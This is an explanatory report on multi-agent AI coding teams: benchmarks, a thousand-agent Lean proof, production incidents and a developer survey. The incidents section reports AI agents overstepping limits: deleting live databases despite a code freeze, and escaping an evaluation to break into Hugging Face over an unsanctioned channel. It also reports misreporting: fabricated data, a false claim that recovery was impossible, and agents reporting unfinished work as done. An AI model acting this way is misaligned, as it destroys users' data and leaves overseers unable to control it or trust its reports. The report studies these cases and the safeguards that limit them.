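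A few worked examples may be the easiest way for a person to check a new function. A librarian can confirm without reading code that a loan due on 10 March and renewed on 5 March is now due on 31 March. If the agent wrote a test for 26 March, it counted the three weeks from the renewal date instead of the original due date.

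## Experiments on whether agent teams beat a single agent

Few of the researchers who built the systems described so far compared their team with a single agent that had the same tools and budget. Other groups have come closer to that comparison by reading records of failed runs, giving pairs of coding agents overlapping work, and running teams and single agents under the same limits. Teams often did worse than a single agent in these experiments, but a lot depends on the task. In late 2026, a team of a thousand agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in little more than a day.

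### What goes wrong when teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected the full records of 1,642 runs by seven multi-agent systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. Experts first read 150 records, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and named the faults they found. Three of them then labelled the same records separately and revised the definitions until they mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model labelled the full set using these definitions, and its agreement with the experts was lower, at 0.77.

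The result is a list of 14 kinds of failure, grouped into three classes. The percentages are shares of all the failures found, and one run can contain several failures.

| Class | Share | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
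| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In an example of a design failure, ChatDev was asked for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", but its agents built one that expects pairs of coordinates. The checking was also poor, because the reviewing agent checked that the code compiled but not that the game followed the rules of chess. In the misalignment example, which comes from a system that operates phone apps, one agent had the information that the username must be a phone number but didn't pass it on. The supervising agent didn't request it and kept trying to log in with the wrong username until the task failed.

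A single agent can also make many of these mistakes. It can repeat itself, stop too early or act against its own reasoning, although acting against its own reasoning is the most common mistake classified as misalignment between agents. All the records come from teams, so the percentages don't measure how many of the mistakes result from having a team.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two systems. ChatDev, running on GPT-4o, completed 25% of a set of 32 small programs. Its product officer agent sometimes ended discussions on its own. When the researchers let only the senior agent end them, the rate rose to 34.4%. Another version sent work back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment, and it reached 40.6%. These rates amount to 8, 11 and 13 programs, so the direction of the gains is more believable than their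 size.

The second system, AG2, solved mathematical word problems. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt that included a checking step raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, while dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised it only to 85.5%. With GPT-4o, the two changes did about equally well.

### Two coding agents, one codebase

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether two coding agents can each add a feature to the same code at the same time. For example, one agent might have to let borrowers renew a loan while the other has to charge fines for late returns, and both need to change the function that handles due dates. Each feature is manageable alone, but the two work together only if the agents agree on what that function should do.

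The benchmark contains 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. The researchers started with 34 real pull requests and, for each one, wrote other features that the project might plausibly add alongside it. This gave 34 pools of 2 to 12 features, and each pair of features in a pool is one task. For each pool, they also wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests, which shows that the features are compatible.

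Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time but can't see each other's files. A program then merges the two sets of changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as different indentation, and runs the tests for both features. In the solo version, one agent builds both features.

Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. The limit of 100 actions applied to each agent separately, so the pairs weren't short of computation.

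The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but made no significant difference to success. One pair agreed exactly which lines each would edit and still failed, because the agents never discussed what values their code should use. The messages that helped were early and specific. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise.

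To find the causes, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand:

- In 42%, an agent had received its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's code would not exist.
- In 32%, an agent broke a promise. One announced a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it as finished, but the merged code didn't contain it.
- In 26%, the communication itself broke down. For instance, one agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no reply.

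Success on 46 tasks fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent adds another feature that has to work, some of this drop would occur even with perfect coordination. A 68.6% success rate for two agents is consistent with two independent features that each work 82.8% of the time. Three such features would all work 57% of the time, and four would all work 47% of the time. The actual results were 10 and 17 points lower, and these gaps are a better estimate than the full drop of how much coordination problems reduced success.

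Khatua and colleagues contrast their result with human teams, but no people attempted the tasks. Two developers might also struggle if they could exchange only text messages and couldn't see each other's code until the final merge. In practice, they would look at each other's branches and merge early. The benchmark is therefore a hard test of communication. A company can make the problem easier by giving its agents a shared branch and running tests after every change.

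### Equal limits for one agent and for several

CooperBench required agents to divide the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared different ways of dividing it, using the same tools, task prompts and overall limit on computation. A single agent got more rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone. The study covers 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

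There were four team designs. Independent agents work without contact, and a program combines their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks and checks the results. Decentralised agents discuss the task with one another in rounds. The hybrid design has an orchestrator and also allows some direct messages between agents.

This table gives the single agent's average success rate and each team's relative change from it. A rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, for example, is a change of +80.8%. It leaves out the hybrid teams because they rarely did much better or worse than the centralised ones.

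| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | – |
| Fixing software issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

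Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations, without waiting for each other. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent can make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did useful work.

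No team did better than a single agent at repairing software issues. The losses were small, and each combination of model and design attempted only 20 issues, so the safest reading is that teams made little difference. Finding and fixing a bug usually form one chain of reasoning, and an agent that has just read the relevant code is best placed to change it.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop paying off once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. The threshold comes from a regression with two terms for the number of agents n:

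0.040a − 0.236aP,

where a is log(1 + n) and P is the single agent's success rate, both in standardised units. Extra agents help as long as P is below 0.040/0.236, or about 0.17 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to 45%.

That number is less exact than it looks. The first coefficient can't be distinguished from zero (p = 0.487), and Kim and colleagues treat the second as only a general tendency because they had just six benchmarks. There are also exceptions, such as office tasks, where decentralised teams gained slightly even though the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. But the rule fitted 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations in the software and command-line tests. The idea behind it is also reasonable, because the better a single agent already is, the less a team can add to make up for its overhead.

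Independent agents were also estimated to amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures refer to the extra work that errors cause during a run, not the number of tasks that fail. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, independent agents failed on 55.6% of the issues and single agents on 47.8%, a ratio of 1.16.

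### Six handovers

Suppose the rule that a renewal runs from the old due date has to pass from the product owner agent to an analyst, then to an architect, a developer, a tester, a reviewer and finally the agent that releases the code. That makes six handovers. If each one preserves the rule with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all six do so with probability

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74.

The rule would be wrong in more than a quarter of the releases, even though each handover is 95% reliable. With three handovers, it would be right in about 86% of them, so removing a role can improve the result even if the agent in that role was good at its job.

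Now add a check after every handover. It compares the new text or code with the original story, catches a share c of the faulty handovers and sends them back to be redone until one passes. If p is the probability that an attempt is correct, a handover ends correctly with probability

p / (1 − (1 − p)c).

With p = 0.95 and c = 0.9, this is about 0.995, and all six handovers preserve the rule with probability 0.97. But a check that shares the agents' misunderstanding might catch only one fault in ten. Then the probability for all six is 0.76, hardly better than with no check at all. (I assume that the check never rejects correct work.)

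A single check at the end is almost as good as checking at each step. If it catches 90% of faulty releases and the team starts again each time it catches one, the final result is right with probability 0.965. But the team then has to go through the whole sequence 1.3 times on average, whereas checking at each step adds only about 5% more handovers, plus the extra checks.

Real handovers aren't independent, and a later agent can repair an earlier mistake if it can see the original request. Including the original story in every handover is therefore an easy precaution. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of what can happen otherwise. The later agents in a forecasting team produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

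### A thousand agents and one theorem

In September 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete version of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is larger than 2. The agents took 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

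Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a second attempt by a much larger team of one lead agent and 999 helpers. The prompt instructed the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers to ask the lead about unclear tasks. Beyond that, the agents organised themselves, using a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work, much as a human team uses an issue tracker. Each helper worked on its own branch and submitted its proofs to the main branch, where a grader checked them.

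| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Direction | A researcher | A lead agent |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform for formal mathematics | A general database and Git |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output | About 6 billion tokens | A third as many |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | A seventh as long |

No researcher steered the November run, though the lead received 19 automatic reminders of the time left. But people had done much of the planning beforehand. They gave the agents the final theorem, 59 milestones leading to it, a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions, and 47 lemmas that the September team had already proved. The agents also ran on a newer model. So the table doesn't show that a thousand agents are better than a few dozen, and Martin calls the run a "toy experiment".

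Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, two billion output tokens would cost an outside customer about $80,000, not counting the tokens the agents read.

The problems Martin describes came before the successful runs. Early attempts at the September proof failed because the agents lost track of what the project had already achieved and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me solved this with a graph that links every statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so agents can look up which unproved pieces are ready to work on. Later, the team tried to run many agents on one shared machine, but more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. In the final version, each agent had its own virtual machine.

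Most software projects don't have thousands of pieces that different agents can work on at once. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of different sizes on web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and then rose, as each additional agent saved less. This measures efficiency, so a larger team could still be worth the money if it finishes sooner or builds something better.

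### What the proof checker contributes

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the one before. A careless agent can waste time and money, but it can't merge a false proof of its statement into the main branch. In the formula for handovers, c is practically 1, so mistakes don't accumulate however many agents take part. All thousand agents run on the same model and may have the same blind spots, but this matters little because the checker doesn't have them.

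People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For Fermat's Last Theorem this is fairly easy, since the statement fits on one line and concerns only whole numbers. The route to a proof was also already known. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalise the theorem, notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the agents' September proof follows an exposition published in 1995.

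The library's website has no such statement. Its tests cover only some possible cases and can't show whether the library needed the renewal page. Someone will also have to maintain the code, which would be extremely hard with two million lines, whereas a proof of that length is as valid as a short one.

Some software work is closer to the mathematical case. When a team moves a program to a new language or database, the old version supplies the right answer for any input, so agents can check the new version against it repeatedly. Anthropic says its newest models helped its engineers complete migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, but it doesn't describe how the agents worked together.

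Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) is at the other extreme, with a goal that nothing can check. Fifty agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in Minecraft with the instruction to build "a thriving civilization". They cut down almost every tree within reach in the first 90 seconds. They also drew up a ration ledger, rules and permits, and sent about 5,900 messages, but spent the run in crowded shelters, short of food. One agent became the leader, apparently because its name came first in the directory. This was only one run of a game, but it shows that a group of agents can do a lot of organising without making progress.

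### Older findings and newer models

As far as published work shows, nobody has fully rerun any of the three main experiments on the strongest models of late 2026. Cemri and colleagues' percentages mostly describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and later papers have reused their failure categories without repeating the count. One of these papers, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), examines agents that work for different people and keep their own private context. It argues that step repetition, lost conversation history and conversation resets don't arise among such agents, because these failures require a shared process. The three account for about a fifth of the failures that Cemri and colleagues found, so the mix of failures depends on how a builder connects the agents.

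Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) gives some more recent support to CooperBench's main finding. It reports that agents work together efficiently when one can call another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but still have trouble when they must treat each other as long-term colleagues with no hierarchy. This fits the success of the Fermat team, which had a lead and precisely defined tasks, but the paper doesn't measure the 25% figure again.

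Kim and colleagues tested newer models, but only on web search. Their regression's predictions of team performance were off by an average of 6.1 percentage points. If the threshold idea is right, better models should make teams less useful on any fixed set of tasks, because a single agent will solve more of them. Teams would then be most useful on the tasks that one agent still can't do.

### More computation or distinct roles?

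A team's lead over a single agent may come from its extra model calls rather than its roles. To isolate the effect of roles, an experiment has to compare the team with the same number of identical agents on the same budget.

Kim and colleagues' independent teams come close to this. In financial analysis, agents that had no contact with each other raised the success rate from 34.9% to about 55%, and a centralised team raised it to 63.1%. So roughly 20 of the 28 points came from working in parallel, and at most 8 from having an orchestrator. Those 8 points may partly reflect extra computation, even though the limits were equal. The paper reports almost the same overall success rate for single agents and centralised teams, but 67.7 successes per unit of tokens for a single agent and only 21.5 for centralised teams, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens.

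Parallel work can also make results worse when there is no way to choose between answers, as with the 35% loss in web search. Checking seems more valuable. It helped ChatDev when work went back for revision, and it helped AG2 when it was just part of a better prompt. In the FlowGen experiments, removing tests hurt results far more than removing sprint meetings.

The Fermat team had no product owner, architect or tester. Each helper specialised only in the statement it was working on, and the grader was an ordinary program. The team's size clearly saved time. If its agents were busy throughout, they worked a combined 28,700 hours, which would take one agent more than three years at the same pace.

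## Incidents with coding agents that had live access

The thousand agents in the Fermat project could do little damage because each worked on its own branch and a program rejected false proofs. Some companies and developers give coding agents access to production, the systems that real users depend on, where a wrong command takes effect at once. Since 2025, agents with such access have deleted live data and, according to press reports, interrupted services. Most of these cases involved one agent rather than a team with roles, but a team's agents would pose the same risk with the same access. In each case it helps to separate what the agent was told, what its permissions allowed and who could have stopped it.

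### A code freeze on Replit

Replit is an online platform where people build applications by describing them to an agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying it out. By the eighth day he was complaining of "rogue changes" and fake data, according to Tom's Hardware. On the ninth he discovered that the agent had deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

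Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" and, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), had told the agent not to change any code without permission. By SaaStr's own account, the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters.

SaaStr writes that the agent had direct access to production data while it was developing the application. In a later announcement quoted by PulseAugur, Replit confirmed that applications on its platform had until then used a single database for development and live customer data. SaaStr admits it hadn't expected this. When some queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands that affected the real records.

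Lemkin was supervising the agent but found out only afterwards what it had done. He had asked to see every change in advance, but nothing on the platform made the agent wait for his answer. The freeze seems to have existed only as text in the conversation. Replit could have enforced it by blocking all changes to the database.

The agent's reports made things worse. According to SFist (2025), it fabricated reports and user data, and it told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. It wrote that it had "panicked" and called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment". The press quoted these phrases widely, but they are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible confession whatever the cause.

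The claim about recovery was false. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin ran a rollback anyway and got his data back. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback function, including its coverage of database changes. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data.

Replit then began to separate development from production databases, at first in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. It now runs the two on different infrastructure. Replit also introduced Plan Mode, which lets users discuss a project with the agent without changing the code and is close to the freeze Lemkin had asked for.

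### Kiro and an outage at AWS

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI tools had contributed to at least two outages at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The better-documented one happened in December 2025 and involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, and Amazon published a rebuttal.

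| | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | 13 hours, one customer-facing system | One cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: an engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Approval | The engineers didn't need a second person's approval | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
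| Second outage | It involved another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | It did not affect AWS |

An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Anyone with that role did have permission to delete the environment, but this doesn't explain why Kiro would delete it. An engineer with a small fault to fix in a live service would rarely start by deleting the environment.

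Neither side has published Kiro's instructions. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated the tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same access. The engineer was also the person best placed to stop the deletion. If Kiro asks by default before acting, either somebody approved the deletion or somebody had changed the setting. Amazon didn't specify which in its statements. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that somebody had changed the setting.

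AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack notes that the company didn't define a "peer" or make clear whether the rule covers access by agents. The Decoder considers the new safeguards hard to reconcile with Amazon's explanation, but companies often add safeguards after a user error, so the changes don't settle the dispute.

### Lost orders in Amazon's shop

In March 2026, Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer pattern of incidents, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting the document was written for.

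Press reports describe two of the outages. On 2 March Amazon's site showed wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 120,000 lost orders. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, writes that Amazon's AI tool Q was partly responsible. On 5 March an outage led to 6.3 million lost orders, after someone changed the production system without the formal documentation and approval process.

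Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, probably the outage of 2 March, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

If Amazon's account is right, the tool's permissions didn't matter, because a person acted on its advice. A second engineer who knew that the wiki was out of date might have prevented the mistake. Amazon also concedes that its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon lost more than fifty times as many orders in the other outage, and the reported cause was a skipped approval, not AI.

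NDTV reports that Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. Engineers must document each change, have two people review it and pass automated checks. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It also told Canadian Occupational Safety (*Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior colleague's approval for every AI-assisted change. These accounts can both be true, because the reported rule depends on which system a change affects, not on who or what wrote it. This is reasonable, since a faulty checkout page loses the same orders whether a person or an AI tool wrote the code.

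### A channel nobody had sanctioned

In July 2026 OpenAI agents went beyond the environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Shivam (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They used what METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) calls an unsanctioned "message board". The attack lasted several days, so people could have intervened, but only if they had noticed the messages.

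Many of the systems in earlier sections assume that agents communicate only as designed. AgileCoder's agents talk in pairs, and LinkedIn's reviewers examine a pull request separately, so that agreement among them counts as evidence. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly reports a particular fault with probability 0.1. If they are independent, all three do so with probability

0.1³ = 0.001.

If two of them copy the first, the probability is 0.1, a hundred times higher, and the result looks just as convincing. A tester meant to see only the acceptance criteria loses its value in the same way if it can access the developer's notes.

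Besides diagramming who talks to whom, the builder therefore has to check which files, databases and network connections the agents can actually reach, and record traffic there as well as in the official conversation.

### Why an instruction is not an access limit

CogniSim's agent Alex had instructions to contact stakeholders but no tool for doing it. The Replit agent, by contrast, was told not to make any changes but was able to change anything.

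A role prompt only makes some outputs more likely than others. If the model still produces a command to delete a table, the database accepts or rejects it based on the permissions of the account used by the program that runs the agent, not on the role prompt.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why some renewals fail on the library's website. The agent has to read the table of loans but not change it. An administrator can give its account exactly that right:

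`GRANT SELECT ON loans TO renewal_agent;`

If the account has no other rights and the agent sends a command to delete the loans, the database rejects it. This holds even if the model has misread its instructions or lost track of them in a long conversation.

An instruction that works almost every time can still fail in the end. If an agent breaks a rule with probability ε at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one violation in n steps is

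1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident is about 1% after 100 steps and 63% after 10,000. A company that runs many agents reaches 10,000 steps quickly.

Agents can also do damage while following the rule as they understand it. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation couldn't distinguish the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased the live one, including years of course data. An instruction never to delete production data wouldn't have helped, because the agent had misidentified the production system. Only Grigorev could have stopped it, and he had given up that chance by letting the agent make and execute the changes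 from start to finish. He later recovered the data with help from AWS.

Instructions are still useful because they can cover matters that permissions can't express, such as keeping a change small or asking when a story is ambiguous. But they shouldn't be the only safeguard protecting the loan records from an agent.

### What ordinary safeguards would have changed

Most of the remedies are older than language models. The first is to keep test and production systems separate. Had the two been separate on Replit, the agent would have deleted test data, and Lemkin would have lost little. Separation means that somebody has to keep a second system up to date and that releasing a change takes an extra step. Replit's documentation warns that some database changes need careful planning at this step to avoid downtime or data loss. Invented borrowers in the test data may also fail to trigger a fault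 that real ones do.

Separating test and production systems works only if the agent can't reach both with the same credentials. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database that it mistook for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

Least privilege means giving each account only the rights its current task requires. It would probably have prevented the December outage at AWS, where the engineer's role was too broad and Kiro had the same access. An agent with narrow rights will sometimes get stuck until someone extends them, so it is tempting to grant everything at the start. Narrow rights also don't prevent all damage, since an agent allowed to change due dates can set all of them to the wrong day.

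Approval is best kept for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data, sending e-mails or making payments. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes AWS as saying that users configure which actions Kiro may take, and Claude Code has similar settings. Nolan notes that some developers let the agent act without asking, partly to save time. If an agent takes 300 actions in a day and each approval takes 20 seconds, a person spends 100 minutes on approvals. If only three of those actions are hard to undo, the person can review each of the three for two minutes and finish in six.

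An ordinary program should decide which actions need approval, since a model that mistakes production for a test system may also consider a deletion harmless. Each approval request should name the system and the number of records affected. HULA's engineers approved plans they doubted, and a vague request to "clean up resources" would encourage the same habit. A clear request would have given Grigorev a good chance of noticing that the agent was about to delete his live database. A second approver can catch the first one's mistakes, but waiting for approval prolongs an outage, so teams need an emergency override like Cloudflare's "break glass" comment.

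A log would have shown Lemkin which commands had run, so he wouldn't have had to rely on the agent's account, but logs don't prevent incidents by themselves. A log is reliable for this purpose only if a separate program writes it and the agent can't edit it. Logging hardly slows the agent down, but reading logs takes time, and a reviewer with 70,000 messages needs software to pick out the unusual ones.

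Rollback limits the damage if the agent can't access the backup, but it loses any changes made since that backup. With nightly backups, a failure at a random moment loses 12 hours of data on average. If the library restored last night's copy, every renewal made since then would vanish, and some borrowers would be fined for books they had renewed on time. Hourly backups cut the average loss to half an hour but need more storage. Rollback also can't undo effects outside the database. Amazon could restore its checkout page, but it couldn't recover the orders of customers who had already bought the item elsewhere.

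## How developers divide work with coding agents in 2026

Narrow access rights and good backups limit what an agent can break, but a team still has to decide which work to give it and who answers for the result. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied how developers make both decisions. They analysed the writings of four early adopters from 2025, surveyed practitioners in August and September 2026, and then examined the respondents' free-text answers.

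### Who should do what?

The four early adopters were Mitchell Hashimoto, Armin Ronacher, Peter Steinberger and Simon Willison, all established engineers who had declared no ties to tool vendors. The researchers labelled each paragraph of their blog posts, and of one recorded coding session, by the main action or responsibility it described. In all four cases, people decided what to build, prepared the agent's work and judged the result. The agent had a supporting role, even though it may have written most of the code.

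The researchers used these writings to predict whether, in 2025, the four would have assigned each of 15 everyday activities to the human, the agent or both. They then asked practitioners who should do each of these activities, and four others, on a scale from 1 (the human alone) to 5 (the agent alone). After removing people who had skipped too many questions, given the same answer throughout or failed an attention check, they had 242 respondents. They counted 171 as users because these respondents used AI tools for software development, used coding agents at least monthly and named at least one tool that can work as an agent. They counted 69 who missed at least one of these conditions as non-users, and could not classify the other two, who had skipped a question needed to do so.

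The table shows most of the activities. "Human" combines answers 1 and 2, and "agent" combines 4 and 5. All figures are percentages.

| Activity | Prediction for 2025 | Users: human | Users: equal | Users: agent | Non-users: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a task must achieve | Human | 83 | 9 | 8 | 95 |
| Developing and criticising ideas in a plan | Both | 54 | 31 | 15 | 72 |
| Understanding the subject or unfamiliar code | – | 49 | 32 | 19 | 75 |
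| Splitting work into chunks that people can review | Human | 27 | 30 | 43 | 55 |
| Judging which information matters for a task | Human | 46 | 26 | 28 | 78 |
| Writing prompts and task descriptions | Human | 64 | 20 | 16 | 72 |
| Building throwaway prototypes | Agent | 4 | 12 | 84 | 41 |
| Writing code and checking it with tests | Agent | 15 | 19 | 66 | 59 |
| Deciding when and why to clean up code | Human | 74 | 17 | 9 | 89 |
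| Carrying out mechanical clean-up | Agent | 8 | 14 | 78 | 46 |
| Defining what counts as evidence that a change works | Human | 73 | 16 | 11 | 89 |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | Both | 36 | 28 | 36 | 51 |
| Final judgment that a change is ready to ship | Human | 86 | 8 | 6 | 96 |

A prediction counted as confirmed if the whole 95% confidence interval of the mean answer fell in the predicted range, which was below 2.5 for the human, between 2.5 and 3.5 for both, and above 3.5 for the agent. For reviewing a change, the users' mean was 3.01 with an interval from 2.84 to 3.17, which confirms the prediction of "both". Among users, 11 of the 15 predictions were confirmed, two were inconclusive and two failed.

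Both failures concern work that people did in 2025 and that users now want to share with the agent. One is judging which information matters, and Ververs and colleagues attribute this change to agents' better handling of context. The other is splitting work into reviewable chunks, which a Scrum team does during backlog refinement. Of the activities predicted for the human, splitting work is the only one that more users would now give to the agent than keep for themselves.

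Users and non-users overwhelmingly agreed that developers should be accountable for an agent's mistakes. The researchers asked about this after the list of activities so that the question wouldn't lead people to keep more of the work for themselves.

The two years are only loosely comparable because the earlier data are an interpretation of four prominent engineers' blogs and the later data are from a survey of other people. Ververs and colleagues also interpret the many answers of 2 and 3 for mainly human activities as a sign of much more agent involvement. But the blogs yielded only a single letter for each activity, so there is no earlier spread of answers for comparison. An increase is plausible given how much the models improved over the year, but its size is unknown. The survey question was also about who *should* do the work, so the answers may not match how people work in practice.

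The researchers acknowledge that their sample isn't representative. They recruited through their own contacts and 21 LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country work in Germany. German and other respondents differed by at most about a third of a point on any activity, so geography probably didn't distort the results much. That comparison can't rule out a bias towards people interested enough in AI to join a group about it.

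Among the users, 91% agreed that AI tools make them more productive, and 68% agreed that they hand over more work as they gain experience. People who used the tools more also trusted them more (a correlation of 0.58). Ververs and colleagues take this to mean that people learn to trust agents by working with them. But the survey was taken at a single point in time, so the correlation could equally mean that people who already trust agents use them more.

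### Three ideas of working together

Respondents also read descriptions of two working styles. In the first, the person and the agent divide the work with clear hand-offs, and the person judges the result. In the second, they solve the task together, which takes the person's continuous attention but leaves fewer misunderstandings. Among users, 34% preferred the second style for a familiar task that is easy to check, and 78% preferred it for an unfamiliar task with subtle requirements.

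The researchers then asked people to describe how they would like to work with an agent, and received 154 answers. Claude Opus 5 did much of the labelling under Prechelt's direction, and he spent one to three hours checking each round. The model sometimes marked the wrong passage or added a label that didn't fit, so the labels are useful for identifying which ideas occur but unreliable for estimating how often.

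Most respondents thought of the work as separate activities. For example, they would question the agent about code they didn't know, then delegate a change once they understood it. In 14 answers, respondents also gave a personal preference without an engineering reason. One, who sees software as a craft, asked, "What is my value by only defining some tasks". Another never wants to write code again.

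A third group saw collaboration as the way developers and agents divide the whole job, including the parts the agent does alone. One described "spending most of my time as Product Owner/QA" while agents supply the technical knowledge.

Ververs and colleagues expect these differences to cause friction. For example, one developer on the library's website might want to write a specification in the morning and review finished code in the afternoon, while a colleague wants to work through each change with the agent to keep up her own skills. Both could call this collaboration and discover that they disagree only when the first complains that the second is slow, or the second complains that she no longer understands the code. A team can avoid some of this friction by discussing the division of work openly, but it will have to repeat the discussion as the agents change.

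### What happens to agents' pull requests

Ververs and colleagues summarise two studies of coding agents' pull requests in open-source projects. In AIDev, a large study of agents on GitHub, agents' pull requests were often completed faster than others and tended to be structurally simpler, but projects accepted a smaller share of them. The second study covers 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in 157 projects. Developers commonly used the agent for refactoring, documentation and tests, and people frequently had to modify the result.

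Part of the speed comes from the kind of work, since simple changes are quick to judge. The lower acceptance is also hard to interpret, because a maintainer can turn down correct code that nobody asked for. Osmani cites a January 2026 study of 33,707 agent-written pull requests in which about 28% merged almost instantly. Agents tended to drop out when a reviewer's feedback was a matter of taste or judgment. In a related paper, 38% of rejected pull requests failed because reviewers abandoned them, so those rejections are weak evidence of the code's quality.

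Direct comparisons of quality are rarer. According to Osmani, CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, compared 320 AI-assisted pull requests with 150 written by people alone and found about 1.7 times as many problems in the AI-assisted group. The comparison dates from December 2025, and the code came from older models.

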